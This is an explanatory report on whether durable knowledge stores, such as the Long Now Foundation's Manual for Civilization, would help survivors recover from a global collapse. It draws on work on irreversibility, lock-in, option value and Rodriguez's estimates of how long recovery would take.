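# Preserving the ability to recover from civilisational collapse: irreversibility, lock-in and the value of a knowledge store

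## What collapse, recovery and lock-in mean

A knowledge store is a durable collection of information, and sometimes of seeds or tools, meant to help the survivors of a global catastrophe rebuild. People have proposed stores made of books, stone tablets and etched metal disks, and have built a few. Whether anyone should work on them now depends on how likely survivors are to rebuild without help, what sort of society they would build, and whether an archive would make that society better or worse. Philosophers and risk researchers debate these questions in terms of collapse, recovery, irreversibility and lock-in, but they do not all use these terms in the same way.

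### The Manual for Civilization

The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit set up in 1996 to encourage thinking on the scale of ten thousand years, began assembling a library called the Manual for Civilization in 2014. According to the foundation's undated article *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?*, it planned to collect about 3,500 volumes, as many as the shelves hold. When the article was written, members and invited guests had made more than 2,500 suggestions, the director, Alexander Rose, had approved about 1,400, and 1,007 books were on the shelves. The foundation also planned to scan the collection and put it online with the Internet Archive.

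The books fall into four categories. "Mechanics of Civilization" contains how-to books on navigation, growing food, midwifery and forging tools. The other three hold history and futurism, science fiction that builds detailed worlds, and a "cultural canon" of literature, philosophy and religion. Kevin Kelly, a member of the foundation's board, had suggested a much narrower "Library of Utility". An early Long Now Foundation announcement describes it as keeping only practical know-how and leaving out literature, history and philosophy. Whoever builds a knowledge store has to choose one of these designs or something in between. That choice determines whether survivors inherit only techniques or also much of their predecessors' outlook.

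The writer Maria Popova objected to the selection, pointing out that of 76 books chosen by Stewart Brand, one of the foundation's founders, women had written one, co-written another and edited a third. The foundation invited her to submit a list too, and she concluded that no list of thirty titles could represent everybody. The foundation's staff accept that any principle of selection introduces bias.

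The Manual is a poor model of a vault that has to outlast a war. Its books line the walls of The Interval, a working bar and event space that receives about 30,000 visitors a year, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Celebrating The Interval's Decennial*. Its makers want the exercise to start conversations and do not predict a collapse. Rose doubted that instructions were the main thing survivors would lack. In the Long Now Foundation post that gathered the project's first ideas, he observed that people living after the fall of Rome had Roman engineering all around them, and that aqueducts "are worthless without a society around them" to maintain them. He added that the billion or more people who live largely outside the formal economy would be better to have around after a collapse than a manual, because they know how to gut a deer. That kind of skill, which people learn by practice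 or from a practitioner and find hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge.

### Collapse and recovery

Archaeologists and historians mostly use "collapse" for the fall of one society. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity, and Roman takes this definition as a starting point in *Theories and Models*. Rome or the Maya cities would qualify, although life went on elsewhere. Writers on catastrophic risk mean something larger. *Civilizational collapse*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world and for an extended period. In this report, collapse means a large and lasting loss of population, technology and institutions across the world,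 with some survivors. The worldwide condition matters because a society that falls alone can relearn what it lost from its neighbours, but a global collapse would leave no intact society to teach the survivors.

"Recovery" is the slipperier word, since it can refer to at least three different achievements.

In its plainest sense, recovery means regaining technology. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes two main steps, regaining agriculture and then industry. Survivors of a catastrophe might still farm and need only the second step, or they might need both. A further disaster might kill them at any point. For agriculture, the paper assigns probabilities to three outcomes, which add up to one. People never lose it (x), lose it and redevelop it (y), or lose it and die out without regaining it (z). The paper also spreads y over time,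 since survivors might be most likely to redevelop agriculture in the first generations, while they still have good seed and memories of farming, or much later, after damaged soils have recovered.

The same calculation applies to industry. If a collapse has destroyed industry, the chance of recovery is y / (y + z). A knowledge store could either move probability from z to y, by enabling people to rebuild who otherwise never would, or leave z unchanged and bring the rebuilding forward by some centuries. Shortening a dark age would spare many generations hardship, but only reducing z makes a permanent loss less likely.

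Recovery may also mean the return of institutions and values, such as courts, schools, limits on rulers and the belief that nobody may own another person. Technology can return without these. People have long hoped that the two would return together. The Long Now Foundation traces its project back to Denis Diderot, who wanted his eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie* to reach later ages so that "our descendants, by becoming more learned, may become more virtuous & happier". This assumes that learning makes people more virtuous and happier, which could be false. Definitions of recovery can also differ on how much of the old order has to return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) holds that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, so long as enough capacity for a viable human future remains or can return.

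The most demanding sense of recovery is going on to a lasting good future. A civilisation that has regained industry and representative government might still destroy itself a century later. Some writers use "the time of perils" for the period when a civilisation can destroy itself and is not yet safe from doing so. A recovered civilisation would have to pass through this period, so Baum and colleagues draw paths on which industry returns and a new catastrophe follows.

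"Recovery" on its own will mean a return to industrial technology. Whether values and institutions also return, and what happens afterwards, are separate questions. In an irrecoverable collapse, humans survive but never regain industrial civilisation.

### When a collapse is an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes endurable disasters from terminal ones, as most later writers do. An endurable disaster may destroy a great deal, but its victims recover or find ways to cope. A terminal disaster annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are the terminal ones that threaten humanity as a whole. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* gives the usual short definition today, which is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction and irrecoverable collapse both fit this definition, but a collapse followed by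 recovery normally does not, however many people it kills.

One difficulty with this is that nobody living through a collapse could be sure which kind it was. Five hundred years of subsistence farming are compatible with an industrial revolution in year 600, and also with none ever. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has worked out a way round the problem. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests judging an event by the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if

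loss of expected value from the event > α × loss of expected value from immediate, painless extinction,

where α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves thinks 90% a sensible figure and 50% a reasonable one too.

To apply this to collapse, suppose that a recovered civilisation would be worth as much as the one it replaced, and that a world that never recovers is worth no more than an empty one. Both assumptions are crude, and many people would reject the second. Under these assumptions, the share of expected value that a collapse destroys equals the chance that civilisation never recovers. To use invented numbers, if that chance were 60%, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not with α at 90%. If an archive cut the chance to 40%, the same collapse would not be an existential catastrophe at either value of α. By this measure, how bad a collapse is depends partly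 on what people did beforehand to make recovery likely.

Greaves's probabilities describe what would happen if the event occurred, not what people at the time believe about it. A case called "Secret lock-in" shows why. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of advanced AI and can never be dislodged, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes for its fall. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. If the public later found out, the discovery would be evidence of the catastrophe and would not add to it. Survivors of a collapse could likewise lose their last real chance to rebuild, generations before anyone could notice.

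### Irreversibility, path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is irreversible if people will later be unable to undo it, or unwilling to do what that would take. Willingness matters because some things persist only through somebody's choice. For example, a ruling group might be able to give up power at any time in the next thousand years and never do it. An irreversible loss also destroys option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

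Path dependence is a weaker notion than lock-in. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. Nearly everything in history is path-dependent to some degree, and most of it later changes.

Writers define lock-in in different ways. One definition, which the survey *What is lock-in?* credits to Stafforini and Vandermerwe, is predictable stability, meaning that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on what artificial general intelligence could make permanent, defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping more than a trivial probability.

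On a continent where a few scattered towns have survived a collapse, a dozen forms of government might each have a fair chance of prevailing in the end. If some founding event then leaves monarchy and military rule with nearly all the probability between them, it has locked in the form of government under the Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman definition, even if kings and generals go on overthrowing one another for ever. It is less clear that anything is locked in under the stability definition, since no single form of government lasts.

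The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best definition he knows and still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which misses the rulers who could change course and won't. If one defines it as persistence instead, one has to decide how much change a persisting state may undergo, and either too strict or too loose an answer gives silly results. The Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman version avoids both troubles, but it leaves no bright line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because there is no exact point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant". MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, and asks three things of an effect:

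- it could easily have failed to occur, had history gone differently;
- it should last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts;
- it should predictably change how good the future is.

These conditions are useful for thinking about archives because an archive's effect can meet some of them and not others. If a knowledge store led survivors to measure in metres forever, the effect would be path-dependent and extremely persistent, but it would hardly matter. A store that settled whether their descendants kept slaves would meet all three conditions. Extreme persistence is the hard one to satisfy, because most of the mechanisms MacAskill describes for making values last, such as institutions run by AI and rulers who do not age, need technology that the survivors of a collapse would not have.

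Here, lock-in means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The term applies whether those outcomes are good or bad.

### Three losses that nobody could undo

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) groups extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as ways of "getting locked into a bad set of futures". A world war could lead to any of the three. It might kill everyone. It might leave ten million farmers whose descendants never regain industry. Or industry might survive, and the winners might set up a world tyranny that never falls.

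All three endings are irreversible, so a government that can afford to guard against only one cannot choose between them on that basis. It needs to know how likely each ending is, how bad each would be, how far the money would lower the risk, and whether a precaution against one makes another more likely. A knowledge store, for example, makes the second ending less likely by helping the farmers return to industry, but it could also make a permanent tyranny more likely, because such a tyranny may need industry too.

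Even human extinction is less final if the aim is to preserve civilisation rather than humanity itself. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at about 50%. If those successors would do as well as humans on average, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first seems. These are one philosopher's guesses, and the 75% figure depends heavily on the assumption about how well the successors would do. Still, they weaken the case for prioritising extinction prevention merely because extinction is permanent.

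People who accept every definition above can still disagree about whether to build the archive. Some think it is worth building because losing the chance of recovery would be permanent, while an unneeded archive would have cost little. Others think survivors would very probably regain industry without it, so the effort should go elsewhere. Some also fear that recovery, or the archive's help, would set survivors on a bad path that their descendants could not leave.

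## The case for keeping recovery possible

People who want to keep recovery possible think that the loss from a permanent collapse would go far beyond the deaths it caused, and that people today can make such a collapse less likely with few resources. Their strongest argument combines a moral claim about the size of that loss with an economic claim about irreversible choices.

### A war that kills 99%

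In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so its history so far is less than 0.001% of its possible length.

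Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with this. Classical utilitarians would count all the happiness that never came about. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would instead regret the science, art and moral progress that later centuries would have produced.

Parfit's comparison takes for granted that the surviving 1%, about 80 million people today, would go on to have most of that billion-year history. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, point out that the usual long-run case for putting extinction first also assumes that humanity would have a good chance of recovering from any lesser catastrophe. They add that recovery depends on how many children the survivors decide to have, which in turn depends on their economic and social conditions.

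If the survivors never rebuild, the war that kills 99% causes much of the same loss as extinction. How much depends on what one values. Suppose that the survivors' descendants remain farmers, that their numbers settle at 500 million (roughly the world's population in 1500), and that an industrial civilisation would have kept 8 billion people alive over the same billion years. Somebody who values every year of life equally would conclude that the collapse had destroyed about 94% of the future's value, which is above the 90% threshold that Greaves considers sensible for an existential catastrophe. Somebody who cares mainly about scientific discovery would put the loss higher, and somebody who thinks that farmers live better than people in industrial societies would put it lower.

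The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both count irrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". According to Baum and colleagues, Parfit and several others argued for reducing the risk of extinction, while Bostrom argued for reducing the risk of any catastrophe that does significant long-term harm to civilisation. On Bostrom's view, a project that saves nobody during a war can still lower existential risk if it helps the survivors rebuild.

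Thorstad doubts that the stakes are as large as this tradition assumes, and uses a simple model of Ord's to show why. Each century of civilisation has value *v*, and in each century there is the same chance *r* of a catastrophe that ends everything. The expected value of the centuries to come is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one; at 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand. The same model can describe a civilisation that has just recovered from a collapse. If we count a world without recovery as worth nothing, a knowledge store that raised the chance of recovery by ten percentage points would add 0.4 of a century's value at the higher risk and about 100 centuries' value at the lower one.

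Those who think the stakes are large usually reply that the danger is temporary. If a recovered civilisation faced a 20% risk per century for five centuries and 0.1% per century after that, its future would be worth about 330 centuries, and a store that raised the chance of recovery by ten percentage points would be worth about 33. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a "time of perils" is weak. The argument can therefore count Parfit's billion years only if a recovered civilisation would eventually become safe.

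### Paying to keep a choice open

Two papers from 1974 changed how economists approach decisions about how much to spend on avoiding a possible loss. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. If the planners build now, they cannot get the forest back, but if they wait, they can still build later. A common shortcut is to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and compare the totals. Henry proved that this leads planners to take the irreversible step too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, likewise concluded that uncertainty about environmental costs calls for more caution towards irreversible developments.

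Anthony Fisher later set out the reasoning in a model with two periods. In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the owner of a piece of land can preserve it or develop it, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns what each choice is really worth. An owner who preserved the land in the first period can now pick the better use, whereas an owner who had to settle the matter in advance could only pick the use that looked better on average. The difference between them is the option value:

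option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E[ ] means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The option value can never be negative, because an owner who knows the truth can always do what they would have done without knowing it, and sometimes can do better. Fisher also showed that the formula has the same form as the value that investors place on being able to postpone an investment.

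Suppose that a collapse is certain and that preserving the means of recovery uses resources worth 2 units. Recovery will later turn out to be worth either +10 units, because it leads to a decent society, or −8, because it leads to a terrible one, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

| Policy | If recovery is worth +10 | If recovery is worth −8 | Average | Average minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
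| Preserve nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserve, and commit now to recovery | +10 | −8 | 1 | −1 |
| Preserve, and choose once the truth is known | +10 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Committing now yields ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1, which does not cover the cost. Choosing later yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because people go ahead in the good case and hold back in the bad one. Being able to choose later therefore adds 4, which makes the project clearly worth its cost.

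The result assumes that information arrives before the choice and that someone able to act on it decides well. The information doesn't have to be certain to arrive. If there is a chance *q* that the truth comes out in time, and people otherwise go by the average and proceed, preservation yields 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is more than the cost of 2 whenever *q* is above one quarter. The second assumption is harder to defend, since the person choosing might be a ruler who would profit from the bad outcome.

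Survivors would certainly know some things that nobody knows today, such as what caused the collapse, who lived through it, and what state the soil and climate were in. Whether any of this would tell them how an industrial society would turn out two centuries later is much less clear. If it would not, the option is worth little. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on the subject in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if learning cannot resolve the ignorance. ("Quasi-option value" is Arrow and Fisher's original name for the quantity in the formula.)

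The Paris planners could keep their options open by leaving the forest alone, but if nobody acts before a collapse, the chance to preserve the means of recovery may pass. Protecting them is more like buying land with gold under it, an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Mining the gold would cost too much today, but an investor may buy the land anyway, in case the cost of extraction falls. Sunstein describes the attitude of people who worry about irreversible losses as "act, then learn".

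The buyer still has to ask what the land is worth, and the same is true of a knowledge store. The example above assumed that a collapse was certain. If there were only a 5% chance of a collapse while the store lasted, the average gain would fall from 5 to 0.25, and a store costing 2 would not be worth buying.

Studies of real decisions have found both small and large option values. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, found that the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

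The 1974 result is also most secure when the choice is all or nothing. When a government is instead deciding how large a store to build, the prospect of learning more does not always favour keeping options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

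### What proponents want done

*Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* (2013), by Timothy Maher and Seth Baum, was the first sustained attempt to turn these ideas into plans for survivors. Maher and Baum complained that almost everyone working on global catastrophes studied prevention and ignored the survivors. They thought survivors might live in small, isolated communities without global trade, so each would have to feed itself and rebuild on its own.

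Maher and Baum work through a scenario, list the environmental and social stresses it would put on survivors, and ask what people could prepare in advance against each one. An asteroid impact, a supervolcano or a nuclear winter would fill the atmosphere with dust and cripple farming, so they suggest stockpiling food where people are likely to survive, such as the equatorial Andes. They suggest "catastrophe-proof knowledge-banks, schools or libraries" to counter the breakdown of institutions and the loss of social memory. They call their analysis preliminary, and it does not show that a library would survive or that hungry survivors would use one.

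In 2022 the idea briefly had a rich backer, the Future Fund, a charitable fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its executives. The fund published a list of projects it hoped to support, including infrastructure for recovering from a nuclear war or a worst-case pandemic, which would give survivors access to the tools, resources, skills and knowledge to rebuild industry. It was especially keen on "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key industrial technology using only what survivors would have. It also wanted somebody to buy coal mines and close them, partly to leave fuel for a later civilisation, and somebody to show that food production could grow quickly in a nuclear winter.

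Members of the public sent in ideas. One person proposed burying 10,000 caches around the world, for example shipping containers holding a wind turbine, a tractor, an oven, basic computers and instructions. Before burying them, the proposer wanted to test prototypes on people with different levels of skill and improve the design until at least 10% of the simulated rebuilds succeeded.

The fund ended within the year, when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later.

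The drills remain the best idea on the list because they would produce evidence the argument badly lacks. If a team of competent adults cannot make a working lathe from a good manual, it is better to find that out while there are still machinists to ask.

### Why act before a collapse

A store is cheap today because almost everything that would go into it already exists and is easy to copy. At an assumed $30 a volume, the 3,500 books that the Long Now Foundation planned for its Manual for Civilization would cost about $105,000. Twenty such sets would cost $2.1 million, excluding buildings. If each set had only a 10% chance of surviving and reaching people who could read it, and these chances were independent, the probability that at least one set got through would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Independence is a generous assumption, since damp, looting and changes in language threaten all twenty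 sets in much the same way. But the calculation shows why proponents prefer many modest stores to one elaborate vault.

After a collapse, it might be impossible to compile a knowledge store. Survivors could have no working presses, no electricity to run a hard drive, and no time to spare from growing food. The people who understood the old machines would die within about two generations. Their grandchildren would have to rediscover by experiment what someone could have copied in an afternoon before the collapse.

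Survivors of a collapse might well rebuild industry without a knowledge store, which limits how much irreversibility a proponent can claim. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, nobody can reconstruct the language, but people could rediscover how to smelt iron ore through enough trial and error. A collapse would permanently end the chance to copy today's techniques, though people could still reinvent them. A store therefore prevents a permanent loss only if people would never rebuild industry without it.

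One alternative to building a store now is to wait twenty years and build a better one. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) argues that delay can beat acting now only if people will be better informed later or the action will do more good later, and only if the gain outweighs what is lost by waiting. In twenty years, builders might have more durable materials and better evidence about what survivors need. But a collapse may come with little warning, and nobody knows how many years are left to build the store.

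MichaelA also suggests trying a smaller version of a risky action before committing to the full one, and treating reversibility as a matter of degree. Both suggestions suit a knowledge store. Its builders can start with a few copies and a narrow choice of books, then correct, expand or dismantle the store at any time before a collapse. After a collapse, they can no longer change what survivors will find in it.

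### Would the loss really be permanent?

A failure to recover may not be final on the longest timescales, although everything so far has treated it as final. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill guesses that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation, with hundreds of millions of years in which to do it. If none did, he thinks aliens might settle this part of the universe.

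If we treat both chances as one half, the region stays empty in only a quarter of the cases in which humans die out. In the other three quarters, preventing extinction changes who lives here but not whether anyone does, so the value of preventing it can fall by 75%.

MacAskill's estimate is about extinction, but it is more of a problem for the case for protecting recovery after a collapse, because humans would still be alive. If the descendants of some other mammal, starting without language or tools, have better than even odds of building a civilisation, then people who already have both should have better odds over the same period. A collapse would be irrecoverable only if something held humans back for hundreds of millions of years or killed them off before they had rebuilt. A shortage of fossil fuels might hold them back that long, but it might hold back a successor species as well. Anyone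 who accepts MacAskill's guess should probably regard most "irrecoverable" collapses as very long delays.

A long delay before recovery can still be a serious loss. If rebuilding took 100 million years, a tenth of Parfit's billion habitable years would pass before civilisation recovered. A delay of a thousand years would take up only a millionth of that time, but about forty generations would live without anaesthetics or antibiotics.

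The estimate also doesn't affect any reason for caring about humans in particular. Thorstad mentions several reasons other philosophers have given for thinking extinction terrible, including the end of every culture and family and the human projects that would never be finished. A civilisation built by another species would not make up for these losses. However, people who care impartially about how good the future is have to compare the civilisation that survivors would build with the one that might arise later in its place. By this standard, helping the survivors does more good the better their civilisation would be compared with its replacement.

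The formula for option value still holds, but its inputs shrink. If the prospect of replacement reduced the good outcome in the worked example by 75%, from 10 to 2.5, choosing after the truth is known would yield 1.25. Preservation would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.25, which rules out the earlier cost of 2. MacAskill's figures therefore substantially weaken the case for an expensive store but leave the case for a very cheap one mostly intact.

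### Spent money does not come back either

Sunstein raises a more basic difficulty with arguments from irreversibility. Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone for ever. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. By this standard, a grant to build an archive is as irreversible as the burning of a library, and so are the years a researcher spends choosing the archive's books.

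Sunstein thinks the idea of irreversibility is still useful in two more specific senses. The first is a loss that justifies paying to keep options open, because information is missing and flexibility will be valuable once it arrives. The second is the loss of something so unlike other goods that nothing else makes up for it, such as a species. The permanent loss of industrial civilisation plausibly fits both descriptions. But only the first supports paying a premium for precautions, since Sunstein says that the distinctiveness of a loss does not by itself favour any particular policy.

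Proponents have to show that a knowledge store does more good than the same money and attention would do elsewhere, and the permanence of the loss is not enough to show this. The obvious alternative is to prevent collapse. Let *c* be the chance of a collapse and *u* the chance that humanity never recovers from one. The chance of a permanent loss is then *c* × *u*. If *c* is 10% and *u* is 20%, this comes to 2%. Cutting either number by a tenth brings it down to 1.8%, so a store that lowers *u* from 20% to 18% does as much for the long-term future as a treaty that lowers *c* from 10% to 9%. But the treaty also lowers the chance of billions of people dying by one percentage point, so at equal cost it is clearly better.

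Some people who favour preparing for survivors also see the value of prevention. Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues, in *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, warn that it would be unwise to make food supplies as resilient as possible, because doing so would take resources from other aims, including prevention. Baum (2018) agrees that it would be better if global catastrophes never happened. But prevention might fail, and Baum thinks researchers neglect the response partly because few of them come from fields that study resilience. This neglect is a good reason to expect the first few million dollars to achieve more if spent on recovery than on a problem that already has large budgets and many specialists.

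Another advantage of a store is that it could help after many kinds of catastrophe, whereas most preventive work addresses only one. A treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, does nothing about pandemics. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, studies the aftermath of catastrophes as a single subject, because survivors might face similar conditions whatever had gone wrong. People could write a manual on growing food and making iron without predicting which catastrophe would come, because it could be useful after a war or a plague.

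This advantage is worth having only if *u* is large enough. If the chance of never recovering were 1% instead of 20%, an archive that cut it by a tenth would lower the chance of a permanent loss by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.2, and would have to cost a twentieth as much to be equally cost-effective.

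## The case that recovery would come without a knowledge store

How much a knowledge store can achieve depends heavily on *u*, the chance that survivors would never rebuild. Most people who have tried to estimate *u* think it is small. They expect farming to return quickly and industry to follow within centuries or a few thousand years. They also think existing libraries and ruins would supply much of what an archive would hold.

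Similar reasoning helped to stop at least one store from being built. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had watched the first nuclear test. After the Second World War he asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming a record of civilisation and burying perhaps ten copies around the United States. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. The two men dropped the plan, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because they thought enough books would survive in university towns that no bomb would hit directly. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from collapse, retells the story from Ord's *The Precipice*.

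### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez tried to work out in unusual detail how long recovery would take. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 under the supervision of Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* describes how to rebuild technology from scratch. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

Rodriguez starts from a bad case, in which the survivors' descendants have lost farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering. She worries little about whether they could recover farming, because people in several parts of the world domesticated plants independently, all within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended around 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation for this timing is that farming needs a stable, temperate climate. If the climate after a collapse were suitable, she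 would expect people to be farming again within years.

Industry is harder to predict, because it has arisen only once. Rodriguez assumes that the right conditions for an industrial revolution turn up at random, with the same chance every year. In that case

chance of industry within *t* years of farming = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the average wait. Her best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. For a pessimistic version, she supposes that if history were run again many times, industry would come as early as it did in only 10% of the runs. The average wait is then about 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000.

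These figures describe people starting from nothing. Survivors of a collapse would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, and Rodriguez guesses how much each would speed up recovery.

| What would differ after a collapse | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials and machines, set against depleted resources | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | × 1.1 to 3 |
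| Surviving institutions, norms and values | × 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | × 0.9 to 1 |
| All five multiplied together | × 3 to 90 (rounded) |

Dividing the average waits by the combined multiplier gives 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one.

Most of the speed-up comes from the row for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the product of the other rows runs from about 0.5 to 9, so the second industrial revolution might take longer to arrive than the first. She thinks surviving knowledge, by which she means the books in ordinary libraries, would at most double the speed. If those libraries survived, a purpose-built store would add little.

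The rows overlap, though. She justifies the large multiplier on institutions by arguing that people could have got through the Middle Ages much faster with the scientific method, which a book can explain. The population row depends on people knowing that germs cause disease. A store that preserved both ideas where libraries had failed could therefore matter more than the knowledge row suggests.

Rodriguez then asks whether a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, might kill everyone before they had rebuilt. Her results fit the usual formula for a race between two events that each have a constant yearly chance:

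chance of recovering first = 1 / (1 + *m* × *h*),

where *m* is now the average time to recovery and *h* is the yearly chance of natural extinction. She takes *h* to be 1 in 870,000, a bound that other researchers derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If recovery takes 3,300 years on average, the formula gives 99.6%. Over all her recovery times, the answer lies between 97% and 99.99%. She also tries 1 in 14,000, a much looser bound based only on the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed, and the worst case falls to 32%.

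The 97% to 99.99% range depends on the formula's assumption that people who survive long enough will always rebuild. This leaves out the possibility of a permanent obstacle to recovery, which is what people who fear an irrecoverable collapse worry about most. If the chance of such an obstacle is *b*, the result has to be multiplied by 1 − *b*. With *b* at 10%, the chance of recovery cannot exceed 90%, however fast the survivors would otherwise progress.

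Rodriguez lists several possible obstacles of this kind, such as a key resource being missing, or people living so close to hunger that nobody dares to try a new farming method. When she published the draft, she thought technological stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Eighty million survivors

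In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population. About 80 million people would be left, according to a summary by A Happier World, a video series based on the book. That is roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but the survivors would have tools, buildings, libraries and machines to take apart and copy. Some would know how to farm, and there is a decent chance that some would be engineers or chemists. The video concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries.

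The date of 2500 BC comes from a rough calculation. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and the population grew by an average of 0.04% a year until AD 1700. At a constant 0.04%, it would have reached 80 million after 7,500 years. MacAskill credits Matthew van der Merwe with a warning about comparing the survivors with the people of that time. MacAskill was healthy when he last weighed twenty kilograms, at the age of six, but dropping to that weight now would kill him. Likewise, the 80 million people of 2500 BC lived in societies that had grown to that size, whereas the survivors would live in the wreckage of one built for a hundred times as many.

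The claim about libraries rests on firmer numbers. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, of which about 700,000 are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. What We Owe The Future gives a more cautious figure of at least 230,000 in countries with no such alliance. Because paper rots in damp places, Rodriguez also counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Even if 99% of those failed, 800 would remain. A few dozen purpose-built stores would be far fewer, although they might contain more useful books, chosen for people without electricity. In either case, readers might not be able to turn the books back into working skills.

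Population might recover more slowly than the optimists expect. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez estimated that after a 90% loss the population could return to its present size in about 100 years if it grew at 2.2% a year, the fastest rate ever recorded, which was reached in the 1960s. She thought it would take about 240 years at the growth rate of earlier farming societies.

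A tenfold increase in 240 years requires growth of about 1% a year, roughly 24 times the long-run average of 0.04% that MacAskill uses. At that average, the same increase would take over 5,700 years. The average is probably too low for survivors with plenty of empty land, since hunger and disease kept populations down for most of history. A better comparison is the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people. The population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. If half died, the population doubled in 200 years, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take about 660 years.

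All of this assumes that survivors would have enough children, the condition that Alexandrie and Eden stressed. The essay *irrecoverable collapse* adds an argument by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that technological progress depends on population size. A population that stayed small might therefore never regain industry. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez worries that groups of survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection, which could leave some groups too small to last. She thinks this is unlikely to cause extinction.

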